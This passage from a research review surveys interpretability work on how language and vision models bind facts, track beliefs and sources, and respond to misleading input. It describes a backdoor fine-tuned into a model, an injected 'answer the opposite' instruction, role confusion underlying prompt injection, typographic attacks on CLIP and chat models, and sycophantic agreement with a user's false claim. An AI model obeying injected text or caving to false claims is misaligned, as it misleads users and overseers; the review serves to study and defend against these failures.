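Training a separate probe for every possible fact soon becomes impractical, since 60 names and 60 occupations allow 3,600 combinations. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) instead read names and properties separately, then work out which belong together. From "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." their method produces WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). They tested it on Tulu-2-13b, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2, using passages about two people, each with a name, country, occupation and favourite food.

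The method begins with one probe for each of these four categories. To get a direction for each value, such as "nurse", Feng and colleagues average the activations at the tokens that express it and subtract the average over all values in the category. At each token of a new passage, the probe picks the value whose direction has the largest dot product with the activation vector, or no value if every dot product is below a threshold.

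These probes yield a list: Greg, nurse, Laura, physicist. To pair them up, Feng and colleagues use an earlier finding that activations contain a part for the word's content and a part that marks what it goes with:

a(Greg) = f(Greg) + b₁,  a(nurse) = g(nurse) + c₁

a(Laura) = f(Laura) + b₂,  a(physicist) = g(physicist) + c₂

If researchers swap b₁ and b₂ and change nothing else, the model answers that Greg is the physicist. The vectors b₁ and c₁ don't have to be similar, so the researchers have to find out how the model matches them.

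They do this by first erasing the distinction. They move b₁ and b₂ to their midpoint, and likewise c₁ and c₂, after which the model can only guess who does what and gives the right answer a probability of 0.5. They then nudge the name's vector in a direction *x* and the property's vector in a direction *y*. The probability rises above 0.5 only if *x* and *y* match in the way that the model uses for binding. The second derivative of this probability with respect to *x* and *y* is a matrix that summarises all such matches, and its 50 strongest dimensions, out of 5,120, form the binding subspace. The similarity of two tokens *s* and *t* is

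d(s, t) = a_sᵀ U S² Uᵀ a_t

where the columns of *U* are the 50 directions and *S* holds their strengths. In words, the formula keeps only the part of each activation that lies in the binding subspace, and measures how well the two parts line up. Exchanging just this part between two names also exchanged their countries in the model's answers, so the subspace affects behaviour.

For "nurse", the last step compares d(nurse, Greg) with d(nurse, Laura) and chooses the name with the higher value. The relation follows from the category, because an occupation always goes with WorksAs.

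Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences and tested them on short stories containing the same facts and on Spanish translations of those stories. For comparison, they asked the model directly about each person. Each passage contains six propositions. "Exact" in the table below is the share of passages with all six right and nothing added. "Overlap" is the number of propositions in both the output and the correct list, divided by the number in either. One wrong occupation gives an overlap of 5/7, or about 0.71.

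| Passages | Probes, exact | Answers, exact | Probes, overlap | Answers, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Stories | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates, after "Always answer the opposite." | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Stories, after the same sentence | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Spanish stories, after the same sentence | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
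| Spanish stories, model trained to answer them wrongly | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 |

Replacing the binding subspace with a random one lowered the overlap on templates to 0.33, the score for attaching three of the six properties to the wrong person. The binding step therefore accounts for most of the method's success.

### Faithful to the text, whatever its truth

The lower half of the table covers two of the three settings in which the model's answers departed from the text. In one, the input began with an instruction to answer the opposite, as an untrusted document might, and the probes' results barely changed. In Lampinen and colleagues' opposite-day test, by contrast, a similar instruction reversed a truth probe's results. That probe read the activations just after an answer, whereas propositional probes read them at the words of the passage, before the model has a question to answer.

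Feng and colleagues also tested a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. They fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers about Spanish passages, and it then got none right. The probes still recovered most of the propositions, but their exact-match rate fell from 0.26 to 0.09, so the training had damaged either the representation or the probes' ability to read it.

The third setting was gender bias. A passage might state that the nurse lives in Singapore, the CEO lives in Canada, the person in Singapore is male and the person in Canada is female. When asked for the CEO's gender, the model did worse on passages like this one, where the CEO is female, than on stereotypical ones. The probes, which tested whether "CEO" was bound more strongly to "male" or to "female", also did worse, but by much less. Some of the bias therefore affects how the model represents the passage, and some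 enters only when it answers.

In all three settings, "faithful" means faithful to the passage. Greg and Laura don't exist, and nothing in the experiment depends on what the model learned about the world. If the input contained "Sydney is the capital of Australia", a propositional probe for capitals should output CapitalOf(Sydney, Australia), and this would count as correct because it matches the passage. Such a probe could detect when a model misreports a document, but not when the document itself is wrong.

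It is also unclear whether the probes detect the situation described or only the claims stated, because Feng and colleagues built each passage from a list of facts that hold in it, so every claim was true in the situation. The lookup outputs a proposition whenever it can pair a property with a name, and it cannot represent "not" or "Greg's mother thinks". The method also covers only a small set of names and properties, and with three people in a passage, the similarity scores no longer clearly separated the second from the third.

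*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) suggests that binding also extends to longer texts in which each person or object has several relations, such as where somebody comes from and where they live now. In Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the activations at each property form a rough grid, with one axis for the order in which the text introduces the people or objects and the other for the order of the relations. Moving an activation to a different cell changed the model's answer accordingly, while equally large changes in random directions had little effect.

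Some readouts show which concepts are active but lose track of who plays which role. A model intending to trick its user involves the same concepts as a user intending to trick the model, with the roles swapped. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) examined the Jacobian lens, which Sutradhar and Roger had used to look for words like "false". Linear probes on the full residual stream recovered who did what to whom almost perfectly in three models. The probes did worse on the part of the stream that the lens can express in words than on a random subspace of the same size. A monitor that only reads off active words could therefore miss who is tricking whom, even when the model represents it.

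### When the situation changes

Propositional probes deal with facts that don't change. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied changing situations and got a less encouraging result than Li and colleagues. Their texts place objects in seven boxes ("the peach is in Box 1"), then add, remove or move objects, and end with "Box 1 contains the". For each of 100 objects, they trained a probe on the activations at the final "the" to predict which box held the object, if any.

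For objects that the text mentioned, the probes on CodeLlama-13B were right less than 30% of the time (chance is about 12%). Probes that only had to decide whether an object was in the box in question were right nearly 90% of the time (chance is 50%). Tang and colleagues also found no running record at the sentences that describe each change. They conclude that the model stores information at separate points in the text and combines the relevant parts when the question arrives.

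The two studies conflict less than they seem to. BART and T5 process the whole input at once, so their vectors at "the first beaker" can reflect an instruction several sentences later, while CodeLlama processes text from left to right, so its vectors at a word cannot depend on anything that follows. Li and colleagues also read each object's state at the object's own words instead of looking for everything in one place. Most current language models also work from left to right, so a single probe at the end of a long transcript is unlikely to recover everything the transcript describes.

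Tang and colleagues also found that the model handles removals by tagging the removed object's word, which makes that object a less likely answer for every box, including boxes it never left. They tested this with cases where the hat is in Box 3 but the text orders its removal from Box 0. The order should have no effect on Box 3, but CodeLlama-13B left the hat out of Box 3 in 84% of such cases, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%. Erasing the tag restored the hat to the answer in 66% of CodeLlama-13B's failures and 59% of Llama-3.1-70B's.

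The activations at the box number contained a better record, which linked each removal to the right box. Probes could read this record, but erasing it did not bring removed objects back into the model's answers. This is relevant to Feng and colleagues' claim that models often represent a text faithfully and then answer unfaithfully. A probe may recover a correct record while the model's answer depends on a cruder one elsewhere.

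### What a character believes

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for representations of characters' beliefs in Mistral-7B, using stories in which a character may be wrong about the situation. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers put a statement about the pitcher after the story and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. They then trained two probes per head, one to predict whether the statement is true in the story and one to predict whether Noor believes it.

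| Statement | Holds in the story | Noor believes it if she saw the swap | Noor believes it if she did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes | No |
| The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No | Yes |

Probes for the facts were accurate on many attention heads. Probes for Noor's belief did no better than chance on most heads, but exceeded 80% accuracy on a group in the middle layers. The table suggests why the belief was harder to probe. The facts are the same in both versions, and in this story they match the milk that the text names last. Noor's belief depends on both the statement and what she saw, and changing either one reverses the effect of the other. No weighted sum of two separate signals gives the right answer in all four cases, so a linear probe can't combine them itself, and the successful heads must already contain the combination.

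Zhu and colleagues call the factual view the model's own belief. But Noor's pitcher is invented, so their result separates a belief attributed to a character from the situation described. It doesn't show how the model assesses the real world.

Mistral-7B correctly answered 95% of questions about what a character believes when the character knew the facts, and 33% when the character didn't. Zhu and colleagues then pushed the heads' activations along the direction for "the character believes this, but it is false" while the model answered. Accuracy rose to 66% when the character didn't know the facts, and fell to 85% when the character did. Random directions had almost no effect. But just weakening the signal for the facts raised the 33% to 49%, so part of the gain came from making the model less likely to give the true answer, not from making the character's belief clearer.

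According to the review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), later work found that these representations of belief improve with model size and instruction tuning, but that changes of wording that should not matter still disturb them, while representations of the facts stay fairly stable. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports a similar linear separation of the two perspectives, belief and fact, in models that also process images and video.

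*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how a larger model, Llama-3-70B, works out what a character believes. In the paper's stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the question is what one of them believes a container holds. The model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind, and stores the marks for the character and the container together with the drink. To answer, it uses the marks of the named character and container to identify the right drink, then retrieves the word for it.

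An activation patch shows the two stages. Suppose the original story mentions beer first and coffee second, and the right answer is coffee. In a second story, the right answer is tea, which comes first. Prakash and colleagues copied the activations at the last token from the second story into the first. When they did this in late layers, the answer became "tea", as one would expect if the word had already reached the last token. In layers 34 to 52, the answer became "beer", which is wrong for both stories. At that stage the activations apparently contained only "the first drink", and the model looked it up in the original story. If the text adds that one character can watch the other, the model creates another mark and uses it to retrieve what the observed character did.

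Much of this is the same kind of binding that links Greg to "nurse", so it is unclear whether the model represents beliefs as such. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) compared false beliefs with other outdated representations, such as a photograph of a scene that has since changed. They found a group of attention heads in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that tracks whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. Later heads retrieve the answer. So a probe that seems to detect "Noor is mistaken" may detect something more general, like "this record is out of date". Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has computations specific to beliefs.

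*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* suggests that an object's believed colour and real colour pass through the same slot. If so, a probe on that slot can find a colour without revealing whether it is the real one. The study also found that the model reuses this slot for beliefs about beliefs.

### Confirming a belief or checking it

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) asked ten open models questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" about 500 true and 500 false claims. The right answer is always yes, whether or not X is true, because the user has just said they believe it. On average, the models answered yes 28 percentage points less often when the claim was false.

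The gap varied widely across the 18 expressions. It was 50 points for "I vaguely remember that" and 49 for "I am certain that". For "I seriously doubt that", it reversed, and the models did 14 points better on false claims. Some of the "no" answers are defensible, since people usually say that someone remembers a thing only if it is true, but that reason does not apply to "believe" or "am certain".

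Nguyen and Salim sampled the models' written reasoning and found that 43% of the responses mainly checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, these responses were right 25% of the time and the others 76%. Nguyen and Salim then changed the instructions to test whether the checking caused the errors. For "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", accuracy on false claims was 48.3% with the plain question, 37.2% when the prompt required the models to check the facts, and 80.7% when it forbade checking. The models could therefore identify the user's belief in most cases, but had often answered whether the claim was true instead.

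In all ten models, attention to the claim just before answering was higher when the answer was wrong, and the difference was statistically significant in nine of them. Reducing that attention in Llama 3.1 8B raised its accuracy at confirming false beliefs from 59% to 71%, while its accuracy at judging the same claims true or false fell only from 83% to 80%. The other models improved little or not at all.

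This failure complicates the search for attributed beliefs, because a model that answers "no" here may well represent that the user believes the claim. If researchers labelled the activations by the model's answers, they would train a probe that mixes the user's belief with the model's assessment of the claim, so they should take the labels from what the user wrote.

### Who is speaking

A model can attribute a claim to the user only if it represents which parts of its input the user wrote. Chat models receive one continuous stream of text, in which special tags mark the system's instructions, the user's messages, the model's reasoning, its replies, and the output of tools such as a web search. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built role probes to measure how a model's activations reflect these sources.

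Ye and colleagues trained a linear probe that outputs, for each token, a probability for every source. For training data, they took passages from web pages and wrapped each one in each of the five kinds of tag in turn. The words were the same every time, so the probe could tell the sources apart only by the tags' effect on the activations. Ordinary conversations would have been poor training data because users ask questions and text in the reasoning tags reads like reasoning, so the probe could have used style to identify the source.

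They then applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening with the model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags in place, the probe assigned an average probability of 85% that the model's reasoning was reasoning, and 3% that the user's messages were. After the researchers deleted all the tags, the probability for the model's reasoning was still 83%. When they put the entire conversation in user tags, it was 85%, and the probe assigned only a 2% probability that the reasoning came from the user.

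The result held for other sources and models. Ye and colleagues put the user messages from 200 real conversations in tool-output tags. In four models, the probes still gave the text an average probability of 76% to 88% of coming from the user, and never more than 20% of coming from a tool. Ye and colleagues conclude that a model represents "tagged as the user's" and "sounds like a user" as the same thing, and that style determines this representation when the two conflict.

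If that is right, a model could treat a retrieved page written in a chatty first-person voice as the user's own words, and attribute the page's claims to the user. But the probes show only that style moves the activations along the direction that separates the tags on neutral web text. The model might also encode the tag along another direction, and probes trained only on neutral text would not necessarily find it. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026), which changed how such probes are trained, calls the earlier version "an inconsistent interpretability tool". Training a probe on text whose style and tag conflict, with the tag as the label, would show whether the activations still encode the true source.

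## When writing in an image changes the answer, is the object still represented?

Writing in a photograph is also a claim in one part of the input, and researchers can control it precisely. They know which object the photograph shows, which word they added and which pixels the word covers.

When CLIP labels an apple "iPod", its image network may not have encoded the apple, either because the paper label hides too much of it or because the word displaced it inside the network. Or the network may have encoded both the apple and the word, and CLIP chose the word when it had to pick one caption. The longer captions that Cheng and colleagues tried point to the second explanation, but they test only the network's final output. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) examined the earlier layers.

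### Two probes on one picture

Hufe and colleagues took ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, and printed the name of a wrong category at a random place on each picture. Every picture then had two labels, such as "boar" for the object and "cauliflower" for the word. They used open versions of CLIP in five sizes, from ViT-B to ViT-bigG. Each model's image network is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and gives each patch a vector. Another vector, the class token, collects information from the patches and becomes the vector that CLIP compares with captions.

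At every layer, the researchers trained two linear probes on the class token, one to predict the object and one to predict the word. The word probe's accuracy was low in the first half of the network, then rose abruptly and ended above 99% in every model. The object probe's accuracy rose gradually overall. This suggests that the word did not overwrite the object, since overwriting should have made the object probe less accurate as the word probe improved.

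Besides its attention heads, each layer has a feed-forward part, which processes each vector separately. Attention raised the accuracy of both probes, and the feed-forward parts tended to lower it. Hufe and colleagues also counted how many directions they needed to account for 95% of the variation in the class token. In the smallest model, this number mostly rose after attention and fell after the feed-forward parts, so they suggest that the feed-forward parts compress or discard information. But a linear probe also loses accuracy when information only changes form, so the drops in accuracy don't show that the feed-forward parts erase information about the object.

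### The heads that carry the word

To find out how the word reaches the class token, Hufe and colleagues added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs that had contained little writing. They scored each attention head by the share of its attention to patches that went to the patches with text:

T = Σ over images of (attention to text patches) / (attention to all patches)

Suppose that in one attention head, the class token gives 0.40 of its attention to itself, 0.45 to the text and 0.15 to the rest of the picture. The score leaves out the token's attention to itself, so the head scores 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. A few heads in the second half of the network scored far above the average, and the word probe's accuracy began to rise steeply only after the layers that contain them.

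Hufe and colleagues then went down the ranking and ablated heads one at a time by setting each head's contribution to the class token to zero. They kept an ablation only if it improved accuracy on pictures with a wrong word. They stopped before accuracy on clean pictures fell by one percentage point, or after ten heads in a row brought no gain. This selected 8 of the 144 heads in ViT-B and 29 of the 288 in ViT-L, the largest share in any model.

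For comparison, they also used software to detect and blur the writing before the picture reached CLIP. The table gives accuracy at naming the object, in per cent.

| Model | Clean | Clean, heads ablated | Wrong word | Wrong word, heads ablated | Wrong word, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 74.4 | 75.0 | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 |
| ViT-L | 79.8 | 79.5 | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 |
| ViT-H | 83.7 | 83.4 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 |
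| ViT-G | 83.2 | 82.6 | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 |
| ViT-bigG | 85.1 | 84.7 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 |

Blurring the word shows how well the intact network recognises the object when the word is illegible. Ablating the heads achieved 67% to 92% of the accuracy gain from blurring, so a small set of heads accounts for most of the word's effect. Even with blurring, accuracy was about four to six points lower than on clean pictures, probably because the printed area hides part of some objects. In those cases the network may well have failed to encode the object.

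The gains carried over to photographs of handwritten notes, where they reached 31 points. The same approach worked on a version of CLIP for diagnosing skin cancer. Misleading text lowered its accuracy on one dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and ablation raised it to 81.4%.

### Finding the heads without labels

The search in *Dyslexify* needs labelled pictures and a separate trial for each head. Its score also measures only where a head attends, and a head can attend to a word while passing on other information. Two 2026 papers by largely the same team address both problems. The first is *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, July 2026).

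A head computes a vector v_j for each patch *j* and adds these vectors up, weighted by its attention A_j. Pick any direction *u* in the space of the head's outputs. Patch *j* carries an amount V_j = v_j · u along this direction, and the head's output carries F = Σ A_j V_j. The July method measures how much *F* would change if the head attended slightly more to one patch. The attention weights always add up to 1, so raising the raw attention score s_j of one patch lowers the weights of all the others:

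∂A_k/∂s_j = A_k(1 − A_j) if k = j, and −A_k A_j otherwise

Multiplying each change by V_k and adding them up gives

∂F/∂s_j = A_j V_j − A_j Σ_k A_k V_k = A_j (V_j − F)

A patch therefore gets a high value only if the head attends to it and it carries more of *u* than the head's output does. For example, a head might give 0.5 of its attention to a patch with text, 0.3 to a second patch and 0.2 to a third. If the patches carry 4, 1 and 0 along *u*, then *F* is 2.3, and the patch with text gets 0.5 × (4 − 2.3) = 0.85 while the others get negative values. If they carry 1, 4 and 0 instead, *F* is 1.7, and only the second patch gets a positive value. The head attends to the text equally in both cases, but in the second it is not passing the text on.

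The text attribution score turns this into a number between 0 and 1:

score = M_text / (M_text + M_other)

M_text is the average value over patches with text, counting negative values as zero, and M_other is the same average over the remaining patches. The head scores 1 in the first example and 0 in the second. Liu and colleagues added text to 1,280 unlabelled photographs and averaged the score over many random directions *u*. By default, they considered only heads in the last fifth of the network and selected those that scored more than one standard deviation above their layer's average.

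The November paper, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), replaces the random directions with learned ones, from a dictionary that describes each head's output on a given picture with a few active directions. This allows a second score, the Clarity Score. To compute it, the researchers take the pictures that activate each direction most and average the cosine similarity between their CLIP vectors. Pictures that activate a direction for Siamese cats look alike, while those that activate a direction for writing, such as product labels, watermarks and engraved plaques, have little in common besides the writing. Heads with low clarity therefore probably respond to writing. The score needs no category labels or added text.

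Both methods suppress the selected heads by making the class token attend only to itself in those heads, so they pass it no information from the patches. In the July tests, accuracy on pictures with misleading text rose by between 8 and 36 points, and accuracy on clean pictures fell by less than one point. The largest gain in the November paper was 46.9 points, from 39.4% to 86.2%, for ViT-H on a set of photographed notes.

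The November abstract reports a loss of up to 1% on clean pictures. That is true of the average over the five models, which was 1.0 point with the Clarity Score and 0.4 with the attribution score, but ViT-bigG lost 3.3 points with the Clarity Score. A gated version reduced that loss to 0.4 points by suppressing a head only when its output was unusually strong compared with text-free pictures. Gating also reduced the protection, lowering average accuracy on the photographed notes with the Clarity Score from 82.4% to 76.8%.

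In one of two control experiments, Liu and colleagues suppressed 20 random sets of late heads per model, each as large as the set the Clarity Score chose. Depending on the model, this changed accuracy on pictures with added text by between −5.1 and +7.9 points on average, and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 3.9 to 11.6 points. The chosen heads did better than the best random set in every model, although by only 0.2 points in ViT-bigG. The choice of heads therefore matters, but a lucky random set can do nearly as well.

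The other control used scrambled letter shapes in place of the added words. The ranking of heads by attribution score hardly changed in ViT-B (a rank correlation of 0.98) and changed moderately in ViT-H (0.79). The score therefore finds heads that respond to writing whether or not it spells a word. In ViT-B, some of these heads also responded to a plain border around the picture.

### What the recovery means

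Suppressing the reading heads could have made CLIP name something other than the word or the object. To check, Liu and colleagues counted in July how often it named each. On ImageNet-100 pictures with realistic added text, the share of answers naming the word fell by 21 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, and the share naming the object rose by 17 to 23. On average, the rise was about four fifths of the fall. In most of these pictures, the object had apparently scored nearly as high as the word before the heads were suppressed.

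CLIP's way of choosing a caption makes such a reversal easy. Suppose the image's similarity is 0.27 to "cauliflower" and 0.24 to "boar", and CLIP multiplies similarities by 100. The odds are then e³ (about 20 to 1) in favour of "cauliflower". If suppressing the heads lowers the similarity to "cauliflower" to 0.22, the odds become e² (about 7 to 1) in favour of "boar", even though the similarity to "boar" has not changed.

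The recovery does not by itself show that the intact network had encoded the object. Suppressing the reading heads changes the input to later layers, which might then gather information about the object that they would otherwise have missed. The object probe avoids this problem because it reads the object from the unaltered network. However, it was trained on pictures with wrong words, so it could learn to discount the word, which CLIP's captions cannot do. The experiment with longer captions avoids both problems because it left the image network unchanged and trained no probe. Together, these three results make a strong case that CLIP usually encodes the object and that the word outweighs it when CLIP matches the image to a caption.

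As in the Alice experiment, the activations contain both pieces of information, and the readout follows the more prominent one. In CLIP, the choice of captions serves as the probe, and the written word is often more prominent than the object.

*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) uses an image encoder that also takes an instruction, which can direct it to produce a vector for the object or for the word. The instruction "Ignoring text, what is the object?" made the encoder considerably more accurate on pictures with misleading text. Because the instruction affects the encoding itself, this shows that the encoder can get both labels from the picture, but not that one vector contains both.

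### Reading is not in itself a fault

The earliest evidence that the word merely outweighs the object came from a few informal tests that Fort reported in *Pixels still beat text* in 2021. Fort also reported the CIFAR-10 test in which correct handwritten labels raised CLIP's accuracy from 87.37% to 100%. The same ability to read text that makes CLIP call an apple an iPod corrected all its ordinary errors in that test. Labels outside experiments are mostly right, so a model that ignored them would lose good evidence.

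Fort also pasted stickers with wrong names onto pictures, then made tiny changes to the stickers' pixels, chosen to push CLIP towards a third category. In one typical case, CLIP still chose the category named on the sticker, but it gave the real object, a bird, a higher probability than before. Fort interpreted this to mean that the changes had made the sticker harder to read and so reduced its influence on the decision. When Fort moved altered stickers to new pictures, CLIP chose the actual object. These are a few examples and not a measurement, but they fit the later results.

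Suppressing the reading heads also makes the models worse at reading text in images. Hufe and colleagues tested their altered models on choosing which word from a list appears in a picture, and accuracy fell by 8 to 30 points. The smallest model dropped from about 56% to 25% with the shorter lists. An altered model is better at naming the apple but worse at reporting the word "iPod" on the paper on it. It discards much of the written claim, whereas a model that kept the claim and the object separate could report both. This may be worthwhile for a classifier, but a monitor that checks whether a model believes what it reads would need both pieces of information.

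### How common the effect is

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) built the largest collection of real photographs for testing this effect. It has 1,162 pictures of everyday objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. The researchers also made a second version of each picture, in which they covered the word with the note's colour. The note still covers the same area, so any difference in a model's answers between the two versions must come from the writing and not from the note hiding the object.

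On this test, 99 models of CLIP's general type lost an average of 26 percentage points of accuracy. Each model chose between two captions per picture, one for the object and one for the word. Digitally printed words lowered accuracy by 36 points, which suggests that experiments with printed text somewhat overstate the effect of handwriting. The drop varied widely between models. One of OpenAI's original CLIP models fell from 99.2% to 33.9%, while a version of SigLIP, a later model from Google, fell from 99.2% to 81.4%. Models with the same architecture scored between 68% and 92% on the notes, depending on their training dataset.

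Chat models that accept images usually combine an image encoder with a language model. Westerhoff and colleagues asked several of them to choose between the object and the word:

| Model | Writing painted over | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
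| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The LLaVA results help to separate the two failures. Both LLaVA models use the encoder that scored 33.9% when it had to match captions on its own. If that encoder did not represent the objects, a larger language model could not have named 84.9% of them. The information must have been in the encoder's output, and the larger language model was better at using it. (This assumes that LLaVA's own training did not change the encoder much. LLaVA can also use the vectors for individual patches, which CLIP does not compare with captions.)

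Newer models from the large companies can be much harder to mislead. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026), misleading on-screen text succeeded on 2.6% of questions about what was visible for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 1.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On questions about the sound, the rates were 12.2% for Flash and 2.6% for Pro. The 12.2% is odd, since on-screen text is not usually good evidence about a sound.

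Open models remain more vulnerable. In the November tests by Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-VL 8B's accuracy fell from 94.9% on clean pictures to 64.5% on the hardest set with misleading text, and Gemma 3 12B's fell from 94.6% to 46.1%. Such errors can also have physical consequences. *Not What You Asked For* reports that in 67.8% of 59 simulated trials, printed labels misled a household robot that relied on CLIP.

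Some measurements count reasonable behaviour as failure. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) added misleading text to outdoor scenes and asked in which country the picture was taken. The text determined the answer in 37.7% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8% for GPT-4o mini, both older models. But the language of a street sign is good evidence about the country, whereas the word "iPod" is not good evidence about a piece of fruit. The detection rates are more telling, since Gemini detected only 35.2% of the conflicts between text and scene, and GPT-4o mini only 13.9%.

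### Do the same heads explain newer models?

Suppressing reading heads has much less effect in current chat models than in CLIP. These models usually pass all the patch vectors to the language model, so the word can reach the answer without going through a class token. The July and November methods therefore set the selected heads' entire output to zero. The July method raised average accuracy on pictures with misleading text by 1.6 points for Qwen3-VL 8B and 1.5 for Gemma 3 12B, and barely changed it for InternVL3.5.

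The November controls weaken even these results. In Gemma, ablating randomly chosen heads helped about as much as ablating the selected ones on the two easier sets of questions, and less on the hardest set. In InternVL, repeated runs of the method selected heads inconsistently in the deeper layers, and Liu and colleagues suggest that this model may have no localised reading circuit. InternVL's errors could still come from either failure, because an ablation that has no effect shows only that the answer did not depend on those heads.

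Telling apart the failures in such models requires knowing that the model can recognise the object. *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) studies conflicts between an image and accompanying text, and keeps only cases that a model answers correctly five times when the two agree. But a model could pass that check by copying the text, just as CLIP could read the right answer off Fort's stickers. SCAM's images with the notes painted over provide a better check, because they contain no word to copy.

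## When a user asserts a falsehood, what changes inside the model?

In CLIP, a misleading word in a picture usually outweighs the object without removing the object's representation from the activations. A user's false claim might affect a language model in the same way, or it might do more damage. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital, but "Sydney" when the user adds that they believe it is Sydney. The claim may have overwritten "Canberra" after the model worked it out, or misdirected the search so that the model never retrieved it. Or the model may have retrieved "Canberra" and still answered "Sydney".

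A monitor that compares the model's assessment with its verdict could catch only the last of these. In the other two cases, the right answer is missing from the place where the model decides, though the model might still produce it once researchers remove the claim's influence. Restoring the right answer this way is therefore weaker evidence that the model represented it than finding it in a run where the model gives in to the claim.

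### Three versions of one question

*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, processes a user's opinion. It uses multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and engineering. In one, the right answer is (D), helium. The plain prompt contains only the question and its four choices. The deceptive prompt adds the user's opinion, "I believe the answer is (B)", where (B) is hydrogen. Both prompts end with an unfinished reply by the model, so the next token has to be a letter.

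Comparing these two prompts can't isolate the effect of the opinion, because the model's answer also changes from D to B, so every component that helps to pick or write a letter will behave differently. Chen and colleagues therefore added a label-swapped prompt, which contains no opinion but swaps the letters of helium and hydrogen. The model again moves from D to B, because B is now correct. Components that matter for both changes help to select an answer, while any that matter only in the deceptive run are responding to the opinion.

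The team kept only questions that the model answered correctly through every swap of letters or answer texts, and for which at least one wrong opinion could change its answer. Of the questions that Llama reliably answered correctly, 32.8% met the second condition. The results therefore cover only the minority of known questions on which a wrong opinion changed the model's answer.

### The opinion arrives before the answer

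Chen and colleagues patched the vector at the last token from the plain run into each of the other two runs, one layer at a time. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting scores into probabilities. Let Δ be the logit of the plain run's answer (here D) minus the logit of the changed answer (here B). The normalized logit difference, the patching measure from the Canberra example, is the share of the gap in Δ between the two runs that a patch closes. Suppose Δ is 4 in the plain run and −2 in the deceptive run, and a patch raises the deceptive run's Δ to 1. The score is then (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5. The patch closed only half of the gap, but the model answers D again because Δ is now positive.

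In the label-swapped run, the score stayed near zero up to layer 16 and jumped at layer 17 (layers are numbered 0 to 31), so the last token's vector receives an answer from layer 17 onwards. The logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the vector at a middle layer, showed the same boundary, with all four letters near 25% until layer 16. In the deceptive run, however, the score began to rise around layer 12, so the opinion reaches the last token several layers before any answer does.

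This timing counters the objection that a patch from a correct run may simply bring the correct answer with it. Between layers 12 and 16, the plain run's vector contains no answer that the model can use, since copying it into the label-swapped run has almost no effect. The vector helps in the deceptive run because it lacks the opinion, and the later layers then find the right answer from the question and choices. For this model and this kind of question, the claim seems to misdirect retrieval. Nothing suggests that the opinion displaced "helium" after it had reached the last token.

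### Opinion heads and answer-retrieval heads

Chen and colleagues patched attention heads one at a time and found two groups. Some heads before layer 17, which they call opinion heads, had a large effect in the deceptive run but little effect in the label-swapped run. Across the early heads, the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.26). The second group, the answer-retrieval heads, is in later layers, where a head with a large effect in one run usually had a large effect in the other (a correlation of 0.85).

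Probes on the heads' outputs supported the division. In the deceptive run, opinion heads strongly encoded the user's answer but did not strongly encode the right one. In the plain run, they encoded neither. Answer-retrieval heads strongly encoded the right answer in the plain run and the user's answer in the deceptive run, so they appear to carry whichever answer the model is about to give.

Before any intervention, every question in the set produced agreement. Intervening on the opinion heads removed most of it. The table gives results for the three models in the study.

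| Model | Agreement after patching opinion heads | Largest accuracy gain under pressure from ablating one head | Largest loss on plain questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% (4 heads) | 44 points | 6 points |
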